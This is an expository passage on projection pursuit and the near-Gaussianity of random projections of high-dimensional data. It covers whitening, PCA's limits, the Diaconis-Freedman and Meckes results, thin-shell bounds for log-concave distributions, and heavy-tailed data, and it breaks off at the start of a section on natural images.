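# Near-Gaussianity of random projections and the rationale of projection pursuit

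## Projections, Gaussian shape and the choice of a view

Projection pursuit is a set of statistical methods for finding informative views of data that have many variables. A program projects the data onto one direction after another, scores each view, and moves step by step toward views with higher scores. Most versions score a view by how far its histogram departs from the bell curve, also called the Gaussian or normal distribution. This makes sense because bell-shaped views are so common. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Duembgen (2024), in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, treats this as a well-known obstacle, since the data may have plenty of structure that most projections hide. The same reasoning applies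 to neural networks, whose layers turn each input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space.

### A cloud of points and its views

Suppose a biologist takes d measurements on each of n animals. Each animal becomes a point in a space with d dimensions, one per measurement, and the n points form a cloud. The cloud is an ordinary scatterplot when there are two measurements, but nobody can draw it when there are twenty.

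A direction is a vector of length one in this space, given by d weights whose squares add up to one. Projecting a data point onto a direction means multiplying each of the point's coordinates by the matching weight and adding up the products (the inner product). Doing this for every point gives n numbers, called the projection, and their histogram is the view from that direction. *Picturing high dimensions*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares projections to shadows, from which a viewer has to guess the shape of the object.

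Six points in two dimensions are enough to see how much depends on the direction.

| Point | Projection onto (0.707, 0.707) | Projection onto (0.707, −0.707) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 |
| (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |

The points form two widely separated groups when projected onto (0.707, 0.707), but the groups overlap along (0.707, −0.707), and nobody would guess from those projected values alone that there were two. Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), in *Projection Pursuit Methods for Data Analysis*, used a similar cloud to show that structure need not appear in every projection, and added that a single projection may not contain all of it. The same is true of scatterplots, which project the data onto two perpendicular directions.

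### Gaussian shape and how to measure departures from it

A projection is a weighted sum of variables, and sums have a strong tendency toward the bell curve. The central limit theorem makes this precise. If many independent random quantities go into a total and none of them dominates it, the total is approximately Gaussian, almost regardless of the shapes of the individual distributions. In the simplest version the quantities X₁, X₂, … all have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and

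(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) / √k → N(0, 1) as k grows,

where N(0, 1) is the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The left-hand side is itself a projection, onto the direction that gives each of k coordinates the weight 1/√k. Real measurements on the same animal are seldom independent, though, so the classical theorem alone cannot account for the bell-shaped views of real data.

Measuring how far a histogram is from Gaussian requires numbers that describe its shape. The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. The third and fourth central moments are the averages of the third and fourth powers of the deviation, and they depend more on the tails. Cumulants are combinations of moments that add when independent variables are summed. The second cumulant is the variance. The third is the third central moment, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. The fourth is the fourth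 central moment minus three times the squared variance. For a Gaussian, every cumulant beyond the second is zero.

Cumulants also give a quick way to see why the central limit theorem holds, at least for variables that have all their moments. Adding k independent copies of a variable multiplies its fourth cumulant by k. Dividing the sum by √k then divides that cumulant by k², because a fourth cumulant scales with the fourth power of the variable. The result is the original fourth cumulant divided by k. The third cumulant shrinks more slowly, by a factor of √k, and those above the fourth shrink faster. The variance does not change, so the cumulants of the scaled sum approach those of a Gaussian as k grows.

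Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, which equals the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It does not depend on the units of measurement. A uniform distribution on an interval of length one has variance 1/12 and fourth central moment 1/80, so the ratio is 1.8 and the excess kurtosis is −1.2. A Gaussian has excess kurtosis 0, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, has 3. In the six-point example, the view with two heaps has −2, the lowest possible value, and the other view has −1.5.

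Averaging independent variables soon brings excess kurtosis close to zero. A projection that puts equal weight on twenty independent Laplace variables has an excess kurtosis of 3/20, or 0.15. A sample of a few hundred points from a Gaussian distribution can easily have a value that large by chance.

A distribution can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian. F. H. C. Marriott gave an example in the printed discussion of Jones and Sibson's *What is Projection Pursuit?* (1987), a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society. His example has three Gaussian clusters equally spaced along a line, with the middle one given four times the weight of each of the others. The third, fourth and fifth cumulants are all zero, but a histogram has three clear humps if the clusters are narrow enough. A search that relied on third and fourth cumulants would miss this structure.

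### Whitening

Shapes are easier to compare once position and spread are standardised. Centring standardises position by subtracting each variable's mean. Whitening, which older papers call sphering, then rescales the centred cloud until its variance is one in every direction.

In the six-point example the variance is 8 along (0.707, 0.707) and 1.33 along (0.707, −0.707), and the two projections are uncorrelated. Dividing each projection by its own standard deviation (2.83 and 1.15) whitens the cloud. The clusters are then at −1 and 1 on one axis, each with values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on the other. The standard way to whiten data in general is to multiply the centred data by S^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix S. This shrinks or stretches the cloud along its principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated.

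Other recipes also work. Rotating a cloud that has variance one in every direction leaves those variances unchanged, so whitening followed by any rotation or reflection is also a whitening, and every whitening of the same data arises in this way. A linear transformation of twenty variables has 400 free numbers. The variances and covariances determine 210 of them, and the remaining 190 describe a rotation. Means and covariances carry no information about that rotation, because after whitening they are the same whichever rotation is used. Choosing one set of axes over another therefore requires looking at the shapes of the histograms.

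Jones and Sibson whitened their data because principal component analysis already extracts information about scale, and they saw no point in extracting it again. Whitening can, however, make structure harder to see. Cook, Buja and colleagues (1995), in *Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit*, give the example of points on the surface of a short, wide tube. Whitening lengthens the tube relative to its width, which makes the hole harder to see. J. C. Gower, who opened the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, objected that whitening magnifies distances in dimensions that had hardly mattered before. Noise in those dimensions can then blur clusters that were clear in the original data. Jones and Sibson acknowledged the risk but kept the step. Cook and colleagues kept it too, since their scores compared each view with a Gaussian of variance one and needed whitened data to work.

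### Too many views

In two dimensions, a person can see every view of the data by turning a line through half a circle. This soon becomes impractical in higher dimensions. Asimov (1983), in *The Grand Tour*, calculated how many two-dimensional views a person would need so that every possible view lay within 10 degrees of one of them. In four dimensions the number is at least 3,258, which would take a little under an hour at one view per second. In twenty dimensions it is more than 10²⁸, which at the same speed would take over twenty billion times the age of the universe.

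Scatterplots of pairs of the original variables can miss structure that a projection onto another plane would show. Stuetzle's encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit* gives an example that starts with two well-separated clusters in a plane, adds eight variables of pure Gaussian noise, and rotates the ten-dimensional cloud at random. The clusters are invisible in all 45 pairwise scatterplots, but projecting the data onto the rotated copy of the original plane shows them perfectly.

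The usual shortcut is principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance. The first principal component is the direction along which the cloud is widest, the second is the widest direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Linear algebra gives these directions without a search. PCA also failed in Stuetzle's test, where the plane of the two largest components showed no sign of the clusters. Jones and Sibson called PCA "something of a blunt instrument", useful for discarding dull directions but dependent on the hope that large variation is also interesting.

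That hope fails if we stretch the six-point cloud tenfold along (0.707, −0.707), the direction in which the two groups overlap. The variance in that direction rises from 1.33 to 133, while the variance along (0.707, 0.707) stays at 8. PCA then ranks the useless view first, although the clusters are as far apart as before.

Gower's own example, a triangle of clusters, is subtler because each view shows some of the structure. Suppose three clusters of equal size lie at the corners of a tall isosceles triangle, with A at (0, 1), B at (0, −1) and C at (4, 0). If each cluster is treated as a single point, the variance is greatest along the horizontal axis, at 3.56, but A and B coincide in that view and only two clusters are visible. Along the vertical axis the variance is only 0.67, but all three clusters are separate. An analyst who kept only the first principal component would therefore count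 two groups instead of three.

After whitening, the triangle is equilateral and every direction has the same variance, so neither the horizontal nor the vertical axis has an advantage. The excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, at −1.5, so it cannot distinguish the views either. The third cumulant can, but it ranks the less useful views higher. Its absolute value is largest, at 0.71, in the lopsided views where two clusters coincide, and it is zero in the symmetric views that separate all three. Gower suspected that scores based on distance from a Gaussian would generally favour lopsided views, and pointed to the paper's own data on three species of beetle, where the one view that separated all three species scored poorly. Jones and Sibson replied that the aim was to find enough views to understand the structure, not a single best view. Their reply is fair for the triangle,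 since two different lopsided views together identify all three clusters, but it is also a concession that the views with the highest scores may not be the ones that most interest the analyst.

### Where projection pursuit came from

The idea of having a computer search for good views goes back to the statistician J. B. Kruskal, who in 1969 proposed finding projections by maximising an "index of condensation" and in 1972 applied the approach to clusters. The method that caught on came from a physics laboratory, the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, where the statistician John Tukey spent four months in early 1972. With the programmer Mary Anne Fisherkeller, Tukey designed PRIM-9, a program that let a user rotate data with up to nine dimensions on a screen, using 32 buttons and a light pen. The user could rotate the data until something interesting appeared, then cut out that part and continue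 looking.

This was slow, and Friedman and Stuetzle recall in *John W. Tukey's Work on Interactive Graphics* that people grew tired and frustrated when interesting new views took a long time to find. Friedman and Tukey therefore added an automatic search, which started from the view on the screen and moved to a nearby one with a higher score. They published it in 1974 as *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis*, which gave the method its name. The score was higher for views in which many points lay close together while the cloud as a whole stayed spread out.

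The method attracted little attention for about a decade, until Huber (1985), in *Projection Pursuit*, and then Jones and Sibson gave it a more systematic theory. Tukey had doubts about the theory and felt that it distracted from finding interesting views. Jones and Sibson wrote that Friedman and Tukey had designed the original score to reveal clusters, but Tukey denied this in the discussion. The first data came from particle physics, with points concentrated along three rods joined in pairs, and Friedman and Tukey had wanted a view straight down one of the rods, so that its points would fall into a compact pile.

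Jones and Sibson dismissed this as a matter of semantics, but it affects what the computer should look for. A PRIM-9 user could recognise a good view on the screen without being able to define one, but an automatic search needs a formula, chosen in advance, that gives every view a score. Variance is easy to compute, but it ranks the wrong view of Gower's triangle first. A score designed to find clusters may miss a curve or a hole, and the analyst often does not know beforehand which of these the data contain.

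## Why most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian

The textbook central limit theorem requires independent measurements. Diaconis and Freedman avoided this requirement by treating the data as a fixed list of points, with whatever structure they have, and choosing only the direction of projection at random.

### Lengths and angles

Take n points x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions and draw a direction θ uniformly from the unit sphere. The projection of xⱼ is the inner product ⟨xⱼ, θ⟩. The theorem has two conditions, which Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, writes out in full. There has to be a variance σ² such that, for every tolerance ε > 0,

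- the share of points with | |xⱼ|² − σ²d | > εd goes to zero, and
- the share of pairs with |⟨xⱼ, xₖ⟩| > εd goes to zero,

as n and d grow. In words, nearly all points lie at nearly the same distance from the origin, σ√d, and nearly all pairs of points are nearly orthogonal. Most directions then give a histogram close to the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². More exactly, whatever margin of error we fix, the share of directions whose histogram misses the Gaussian by more than that margin goes to zero.

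Whitening guarantees that a typical pair of points in high-dimensional data is nearly orthogonal. For centred data, the average of ⟨xⱼ, xₖ⟩² over all pairs equals λ₁² + … + λ_d², where the λs are the variances along the principal axes. Whitening makes every λ equal to 1, so this average is d and a typical inner product is about √d. The squared lengths also average d, so the cosine of a typical angle is about 1/√d. In a thousand dimensions the cosine is about 0.03, which puts the angle roughly two degrees away from a right angle.

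Without whitening, it is enough that no principal axis keeps a fixed share of the total variance as the dimension grows. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that this condition is also necessary for any rotated copy of a cloud with independent coordinates.

However, whitening does not equalise the lengths. If they vary widely, most projections resemble a scale mixture of Gaussians (a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent random size) rather than a single Gaussian. Dümbgen and Zerial proved that the two conditions cannot be weakened, because when either fails, the histograms from random directions do not converge to a Gaussian.

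### From one point to a whole histogram

The proof starts with a single point x of length √d. The sphere looks the same from every side, so we can turn the axes until x lies along the first one, and its projection is then √d·θ₁. Over all directions θ, this number has a density proportional to

(1 − t²/d)^((d−3)/2),

which approaches the Gaussian curve e^(−t²/2) as d grows. Meckes (2011), in *Projections of probability distributions*, credits the first rigorous proof to a 1906 monograph by Émile Borel, though many papers call the result Poincaré's lemma. The approximation is already good in moderate dimensions. The excess kurtosis of √d·θ₁ is −6/(d+2), or −0.06 when d is 100.

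This describes the projections of a single point onto many directions, but a histogram shows how all n points project onto one direction. Let F(θ) be the share of the points whose projections onto θ land in a fixed interval, say from 0 to 1, which holds 34% of a standard Gaussian. The average of F over all directions equals the average of the individual points' chances of landing in the interval when θ is random. Nearly all the points have the right length, so nearly all of these chances are close to 34%, and so is the average of F.

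We still have to show that F hardly varies from one direction to the next. Its variance is the average, over all n² ordered pairs of points, of the covariance between the event that xⱼ lands in the interval and the event that xₖ does. If the two points are orthogonal, their projections are √d·θ₁ and √d·θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are two coordinates of the same random unit vector. These are almost independent when d is large, because the only link between them is that the squares of all d coordinates must add up to one, which barely constrains any two of them. The covariance is therefore close to zero for nearly every pair. The n pairs that match a point with itself add at most 1/(4n) to the variance. So the variance of F goes to zero, and almost every direction puts about 34% of the points between 0 and 1. Repeating the argument for many narrow intervals gives the whole histogram.

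Dümbgen and Zerial use a neater version of this argument, from a 1952 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. They draw two points independently from the cloud and project both onto the same random direction. The histograms approach a fixed shape exactly when the two projections behave like two independent draws from that shape. This equivalence also shows that the conditions are necessary.

In 1978, before Diaconis and Freedman's paper, V. N. Sudakov proved one half of the argument, which is that most projections resemble one another. According to *Berry-Esseen Bounds for typical weighted sums* (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2017), the result requires only a bound on the largest variance in any direction, and the projections then cluster around their average over all directions. Sudakov's theorem does not determine the shape of that average, which is Gaussian if the points have nearly equal lengths.

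### Points on the axes

The theorem holds even for data that look nothing like a cloud. Suppose there is one point on each of the d coordinate axes, at distance √d from the origin. All the points, viewed as vectors, have the same length, and every pair is orthogonal. When d is large, most projections of these points look roughly Gaussian, although having only as many points as dimensions might suggest that every view would be sparse and irregular.

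Projecting the i-th point onto θ gives √d·θᵢ, so the histogram shows the coordinates of θ, scaled up by √d. We can draw a random direction θ by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and dividing each by the length of the vector they form. The projected points are therefore a sample of d Gaussian numbers, apart from one common rescaling.

Projecting the same cloud onto one of the axes sends one point to √d and all the others to 0. For d = 1,000, 999 values are 0 and one is 31.6, and the excess kurtosis is 995. In general it is d − 5 + 1/(d−1), or about d. The projection onto the direction that weights all the axes equally is also unusual, because it sends every point to exactly 1.

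In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) call the corners of a simplex their most surprising example. A simplex generalises the triangle and tetrahedron, and in D dimensions it has D + 1 corners, the fewest points that can span the space. They print a random two-dimensional projection of the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex next to 1,001 points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and ask in the caption which is which.

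### Independent coordinates

The second example allows a full calculation. Suppose the coordinates of the data are independent, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, and suppose there are so many points that sampling error does not matter. Since fourth cumulants add and scale with the fourth power, the projection onto θ, which has variance 1, has an excess kurtosis of

κ(θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴ + … + θ_d⁴).

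The sum of the θᵢ⁴ is 1 when θ is an axis and falls to 1/d when all the weights are equal. We can find its average over random directions using a vector g of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, whose direction is uniformly random and independent of its length. The average of g₁⁴, which is 3, therefore equals the average of θ₁⁴ times the average of |g|⁴, which is d(d+2). Each θᵢ⁴ averages 3/(d(d+2)), so the sum averages 3/(d+2) and the average excess kurtosis is 3κ/(d+2).

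For 100 coordinates with the excess kurtosis of a Laplace distribution, κ = 3, the values are as follows.

| Direction | Sum of θᵢ⁴ | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights on two axes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal weights on ten axes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Random direction, on average | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| Equal weights on all 100 axes | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A random direction has an excess kurtosis above 1 only if the fourth powers of its weights sum to more than 1/3. This is unlikely, and by far the most likely way for it to happen is for one weight to be about 0.757 in absolute value while the other 99 share the remainder randomly, as usual. The large weight then contributes 0.328 to the sum and the other 99 together contribute about 0.005. Such a direction lies within 41 degrees of one of the axes.

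Such a direction would be easy to find in three dimensions, where caps of 41 degrees around both ends of a single axis cover about a quarter of the sphere. In 100 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given axis. The share of the sphere with θ₁² above u shrinks like (1 − u)^((d−1)/2), and for u = 0.573 and d = 100 it is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. Across all 100 axes, the total is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who looked at one random view per second would expect to wait more than five billion years to find such a direction, even though there are 100 directions in which the excess kurtosis is 3.

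### Bounds for a given data set

Diaconis and Freedman's theorem describes a limit, but an analyst has one data set with a particular n and d. Meckes proved bounds that apply to finite n and d. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives them for projections onto a single direction, and Meckes's 2009 paper gives them for projections onto several directions at once.

The bounds use the bounded-Lipschitz distance. This is the largest gap between a function's average over the projected data and its average under the Gaussian, among all functions that stay between −1 and 1 and whose slope is never steeper than 1. Two numbers, A and B, describe the data, which for simplicity have σ = 1. A is the average of | |xⱼ|² − d |, so it measures how unequal the lengths are. B is the largest variance in any direction, which is 1 for whitened data.

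The averaged histogram, taken over all directions, is within (A + 2)/(d − 1) of the Gaussian. For the corners of a cube centred at the origin, all the lengths are equal, A is zero, and the bound is 2/(d − 1). Individual directions stay close to the average because a small turn of θ changes the histogram only slightly, and a function that changes slowly over a high-dimensional sphere is nearly constant on most of it. This fact, the concentration of measure, gives an exponential bound. As Meckes shows, once d is large enough for the chosen ε,

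P(distance from the Gaussian > ε) ≤ √(π/2) · exp(−dε²/(128B)).

If a random direction has probability p of giving a view further than ε from the Gaussian, an analyst who draws directions at random needs 1/p draws on average to find such a view. By this bound, that average is at least 0.8 · exp(dε²/(128B)), which grows exponentially with the dimension d.

The formula is more useful for showing how the quantities scale than for calculating actual values. Here "large enough" means that ε must exceed roughly 2C/d^(2/13) for whitened data, where C is an unspecified constant greater than 1. Even if C were 1, a distance of 0.1 would require nearly 300 million dimensions. In that many dimensions, the guaranteed wait, counted in draws, is a number with about ten thousand digits. The calculation with 100 Laplace coordinates shows that the effect is already strong in far fewer dimensions than the general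 bound requires. The bound is loose because it must cover the worst data set with the same A and B, and because steps in the proof weaken it further. Meckes later improved the rate, showing that for whitened data with A no larger than a constant times √d, the average distance is at most a constant times (1 + log d)/d^(2/7).

### Projections onto more than one direction

The same reasoning applies to scatterplots and to projections onto k perpendicular directions for any fixed k. It fails if k grows too fast with d, since a projection that keeps all d dimensions keeps all the structure.

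Meckes's 2009 bound goes to zero if k is at most a small constant times √(log d). Versions of that paper also give the figure as log d, which Meckes later called a misprint. The 2011 paper replaced it with a sharper threshold. Most k-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian if k is below 2 log d / log log d (with natural logarithms), but this can fail above that value. The threshold grows very slowly, from about 7 for a thousand dimensions to about 10 for a million. These figures are only rough guides because the result is asymptotic and doesn't give the exact cut-off for any particular d.

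A data set with two points on every axis, at √d and −√d, shows that the threshold on k cannot be raised. Any projection of these data still has only 2d points. In k dimensions, a Gaussian puts only about (e/k)^(k/2) of its mass in the ball of radius 1 around any one of them, so once k is above the threshold, all 2d balls together hold almost none of it. A function that equals 1 at the points and falls to 0 at distance 1 then averages 1 on the data and nearly 0 under the Gaussian, whichever k-dimensional projection we choose.

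But the example is only weak evidence about visible structure, because the argument uses only the number of points, and 2d points drawn from a genuine k-dimensional Gaussian would fail the same test. Dasgupta and colleagues use a coarser measure, the largest error in the share of points that falls in any single ball. For whitened data, their bound on this error is of order (k²/D)^(1/4), leaving out logarithmic factors, where D is the original dimension. The bound goes to zero as long as k grows more slowly than √D, which is far beyond Meckes's threshold. The two results are compatible because the gaps between 2d scattered points don't produce a large error in any single ball. The number of dimensions a projection can have before it stops looking Gaussian therefore depends on how fine the measure is.

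Dasgupta and colleagues wanted to explain why the Gaussian often fits a single measurement well, such as birth weight, but almost never fits high-dimensional data. Random projection offers one explanation, if measurements behave somewhat like random combinations of many underlying variables. This explanation is plausible, but their paper does not show that birth weight is such a combination.

### Convex bodies and thin shells

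After whitening, the only condition left to check is that the points have nearly equal lengths. Suppose a random point X has independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ. Then |X|² has mean d and variance (κ + 2)d. With Laplace coordinates, typical lengths run from about 9 to 11 in 100 dimensions and from about 99 to 101 in 10,000 dimensions. The spread in lengths stays about the same as the lengths grow, so it becomes small relative to them.

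Convexity has been the most fruitful substitute for independence. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as a ball, a cube and a solid simplex do. Klartag's *A Central Limit Theorem for Convex Sets* (2006) proved that a random point from any high-dimensional convex set has at least one nearly Gaussian projection, and that after whitening most projections are nearly Gaussian. The size of the error depends on the dimension, not on the shape of the set. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a mixture of two Gaussians can have no nearly Gaussian projection, as Klartag's *On nearly radial marginals of high-dimensional probability measures* (2008) points out.

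The proof rests on showing that the points lie in a thin shell. Klartag's original argument gave a shell of width √d/log d, only barely thinner than its radius of √d. Over the following years several mathematicians brought the width down to d^(2/5), d^(3/8), d^(1/3) and d^(1/4), and then to ever smaller functions of log d. In 2024 or shortly after, Qingyang Guan reached log log d. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, finally removed the dependence on the dimension. For any whitened log-concave distribution,

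E(|X| − √d)² ≤ C,

where C is the same constant in every dimension. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Uniform distributions on convex sets belong to this class, and so do Gaussians and products of exponential distributions.

*Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (Chen and Klartag, 2026) gives the best constant, with a proof that GPT-5.6 Pro produced in response to Chen's prompts. The variance of |X|² is at most 8d, a bound that independent exponential coordinates attain. C can therefore be 8. For any whitened log-concave distribution in 10,000 dimensions, the typical length is 100, and the root-mean-square deviation from it is less than 3.

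In October 2026, *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) proved a 1995 conjecture that has the thin-shell bound as a special case. ChatGPT supplied most of the proofs. In one form, the conjecture is that the variance of any smooth function of X is at most a constant times the function's average squared slope. The function |X|² has slope 2|X|, and |X|² averages d, so its variance is at most a constant times 4d. This is the thin-shell bound without the sharp constant.

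When data concentrate in a thin shell, most of their projections are close to Gaussian. *Revisiting the Bobkov-Chistyakov-Götze theorem on approximately Gaussian marginals* (Klartag, 2026) shows how close they are for a whitened log-concave distribution in d dimensions. In at least 90% of directions, the cumulative distribution of the projection differs from that of the Gaussian by at most a constant divided by d at every point. Earlier work had the same rate with an extra logarithmic factor, and the uniform distribution on a cube shows that no faster rate holds in general.

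If flipping the sign of any coordinate also leaves the distribution unchanged, the gap in each direction θ is at most a constant times θ₁⁴ + … + θ_d⁴, the same sum that determined the excess kurtosis for independent coordinates. This sum is about 3/d for a typical direction but 1 along a coordinate axis, where the bound is useless and the projection, a single coordinate, need not be close to Gaussian.

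Random weights can bring a sum closer to Gaussian than the equal weights of the textbook central limit theorem. Suppose the sum is of d independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1. With equal weights 1/√d, its possible values are 2/√d apart, so its cumulative distribution rises in steps. With 100 tosses the middle step has a height of about 0.08, so any smooth curve must miss the distribution by at least about 0.04 somewhere. Klartag notes that earlier work with Sasha Sodin covers this case, since the result for independent coordinates requires only bounded fourth moments. For most random directions the gap from the Gaussian is of order 1/d, compared with 1/√d for equal weights, because unequal weights break up the regular spacing of the values.

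The convexity theorems assume very little about dependence between coordinates, but they exclude much of what a data analyst hopes to find. A log-concave density has a single peak and tails no heavier than exponential, so the theorems don't cover data with well-separated clusters or very heavy-tailed variables. For real data, it is more useful to whiten the points and measure how much their lengths vary.

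### Most directions and all directions

Every result so far allows exceptions, and the examples contain some, but some papers state the theorem without them. For example, in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) write that Diaconis and Freedman showed that, under fairly mild conditions, all low-dimensional projections are Gaussian when the sampling ratio n/d (points divided by dimensions) grows without bound.

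The corners of a cube show that some projections can be far from Gaussian even when n/d is large and most projections are close to Gaussian. A d-dimensional cube with corners at coordinates ±1 has 2^d corners, so if the data consist of all of them, n/d grows extremely fast with d. Every corner is at distance √d from the origin and the variance is 1 in every direction, so both of Diaconis and Freedman's conditions hold, and most projections are close to Gaussian. But the projection onto any coordinate axis has half the points at −1 and half at 1, with an excess kurtosis of −2, for every d.

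What a large sampling ratio does guarantee is that the sample represents its population well from every side at once. Suppose the n points are independent draws from some distribution. For each direction, compare the cumulative distribution of the sample's projection with that of the population's projection, and take the largest gap over all directions. By an inequality that Dümbgen and Zerial quote from the theory of empirical processes, this worst gap is on average at most a constant times √(d/n). If the population is Gaussian, all of its projections are Gaussian, and all projections of a large enough sample must be nearly Gaussian too. Huang and colleagues study Gaussian data, for which their summary is correct. (When n/d stays bounded, even Gaussian data have some clearly non-Gaussian projections.)

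If the population has non-Gaussian projections, the same inequality implies that more data make them clearer. For example, in a large random sample of the cube's corners, the projection onto an axis still has two spikes, and their heights approach one half as the sample grows.

Random projections that look Gaussian are therefore poor evidence that a data set is Gaussian. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that data are multivariate normal because several projections look normal, and add that even small differences between projections may deserve attention. Dasgupta and colleagues examined images of the handwritten digit 1, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the speech sound "s". Typical random projections of all three data sets looked like Gaussians or scale mixtures of Gaussians, but projections onto the leading principal components suggested that some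 projections were clearly non-Gaussian.

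## Data that look non-Gaussian from every direction

In some data sets every projection has heavy tails, and in others most random projections show two humps, so neither shape by itself shows that a direction is special. These patterns appear when one of Diaconis and Freedman's conditions fails, either because the data vectors have very different lengths or because many pairs of them are far from orthogonal.

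### Points of different lengths

Dümbgen and Zerial worked out exactly when most views share a common shape, Gaussian or not. Draw two points X and X′ independently from the data and let the dimension d grow. The histograms from most directions approach one fixed shape if, and only if,

- |X|²/d settles into a fixed distribution R, and
- ⟨X, X′⟩/d goes to zero in probability.

The shape is then that of √V·g, a scale mixture of Gaussians, where V has the distribution R and g is an independent standard Gaussian. Points of a given length contribute a Gaussian whose width is proportional to that length, and the histogram is the sum of these Gaussians. Most views therefore look alike as long as the lengths have a stable distribution, even if the lengths differ. The common shape is a single Gaussian when that distribution is concentrated at one value.

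The variance of √V·g is E(V) and its fourth moment is 3E(V²), so its excess kurtosis is

3·Var(V)/E(V)²,

which is never negative. The shape is also symmetric, with a single peak at zero. Typical views of high-dimensional data can therefore share heavy tails, but they cannot share a skew, two humps or clearly light tails. If random views regularly show any of these, the likely reason is that pairs of points are far from orthogonal.

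Data can be equally heavy-tailed in every direction, in which case a search for the most heavy-tailed direction can't single one out. For example, take a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and multiply it by an independent random factor √V, where V is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The original vector's projection onto any direction is standard Gaussian, so the new vector's projection is √V times a standard Gaussian. Its variance is the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1. Its fourth moment is three times the average of 0.25 and 2.25, which is 3.75. The excess kurtosis is therefore 0.75 in every direction, for any d.

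The same value would mean something different in the earlier example of 100 independent Laplace coordinates. The average over random directions there is 0.088, while a direction with equal weight on four of the axes has a value of 0.75. Someone who found that direction would learn which four coordinates it combines.

The structure in the two-size data lies in the lengths of the points. In 100 dimensions, the points with V = 0.5 have lengths of about 7 and those with V = 1.5 have lengths of about 12, with little overlap. A histogram of the lengths shows two clear groups, while every projection has a single peak. In any data whose distribution looks the same from all sides, any structure likewise lies in the lengths. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, no linear projection can remove the heavy tail of such a distribution, because the random length multiplies every projection equally.

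A few very long vectors have a much larger effect. Suppose that one Gaussian vector in a thousand is stretched to about 32 times its length, so that V is 1,000 for that vector and 1 for the rest. The excess kurtosis is then about 750 in every direction. This example is relevant in practice because some language models produce token vectors of extreme length.

Data with independent coordinates can also have this problem. In an example from Dümbgen and Zerial, each of the d coordinates is independently √d with probability λ/d and zero otherwise, so |X|²/d is the number of non-zero coordinates. For large d, this number has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean and variance λ, which gives the typical projection an excess kurtosis of 3/λ. When λ = 1, the excess kurtosis is 3, and about 37% of the points have all their coordinates equal to zero, so they project to zero in every direction.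 When λ = 100, the excess kurtosis is only 0.03.

The earlier formula for independent coordinates, 3κ/(d+2), gives the same answer. The excess kurtosis κ of a single coordinate is about d/λ here, so it grows with d about as fast as the division by d+2 reduces it.

### Points that share a direction

Pairs of points can fail to be nearly orthogonal because the data are not centred. If every point is the sum of a common vector μ and independent noise, and |μ|² is a fixed multiple of d, then any two points make an angle well below 90 degrees. The projections are still close to Gaussian, but their centre ⟨μ, θ⟩ changes with the direction θ, and subtracting the mean from the data corrects this.

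Centring does not help when the points contain different amounts of a common component. Suppose the data form two equal Gaussian clusters, centred at √d and −√d on the first axis, each with variance 1 in every direction. Each centre is then as far from the origin as a typical point is from its own centre. Two points from the same cluster make an angle of about 60 degrees, and two points from different clusters make an angle of about 120 degrees.

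When the data are projected onto direction θ, the cluster centres fall at √d·θ₁ and −√d·θ₁, and each cluster is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Two equal Gaussians form separate humps when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the projection has two humps when |√d·θ₁| > 1. Over random directions √d·θ₁ is nearly a standard Gaussian, so about 32% of projections have two humps. If the centres are three times as far out, about 74% do. The median excess kurtosis over directions is −0.20 with the original centres and −1.29 with the more distant ones. The typical projection is no longer a scale mixture, and its shape changes with direction.

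The error bound in Dasgupta and colleagues' theorem grows with the eccentricity of the data, a measure that increases with the largest variance in any direction. Two well-separated clusters make the eccentricity so large that the bound is almost meaningless. For clustered data, they suggest applying the theorem to each cluster separately. In a typical projection, each cluster then looks like a scale mixture of Gaussians, and the clusters stay apart.

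Whitening shrinks the first axis, so the clusters disappear from nearly all random views. The projection onto the first axis still shows them, as two narrow spikes, and has an excess kurtosis close to −2. An analyst who whitens the data therefore needs a search to find clusters that a few random projections of the original data would probably have shown. This is a good reason to look at some random views before whitening.

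### Heavy tails in natural images

Photographs are the best-known example of data with heavy tails in every direction. A patch of 12 × 12 pixels is a point in 144 dimensions. Image researchers represent a direction by a filter, a grid of 144 weights, and the filter's output is its inner product with the patch.

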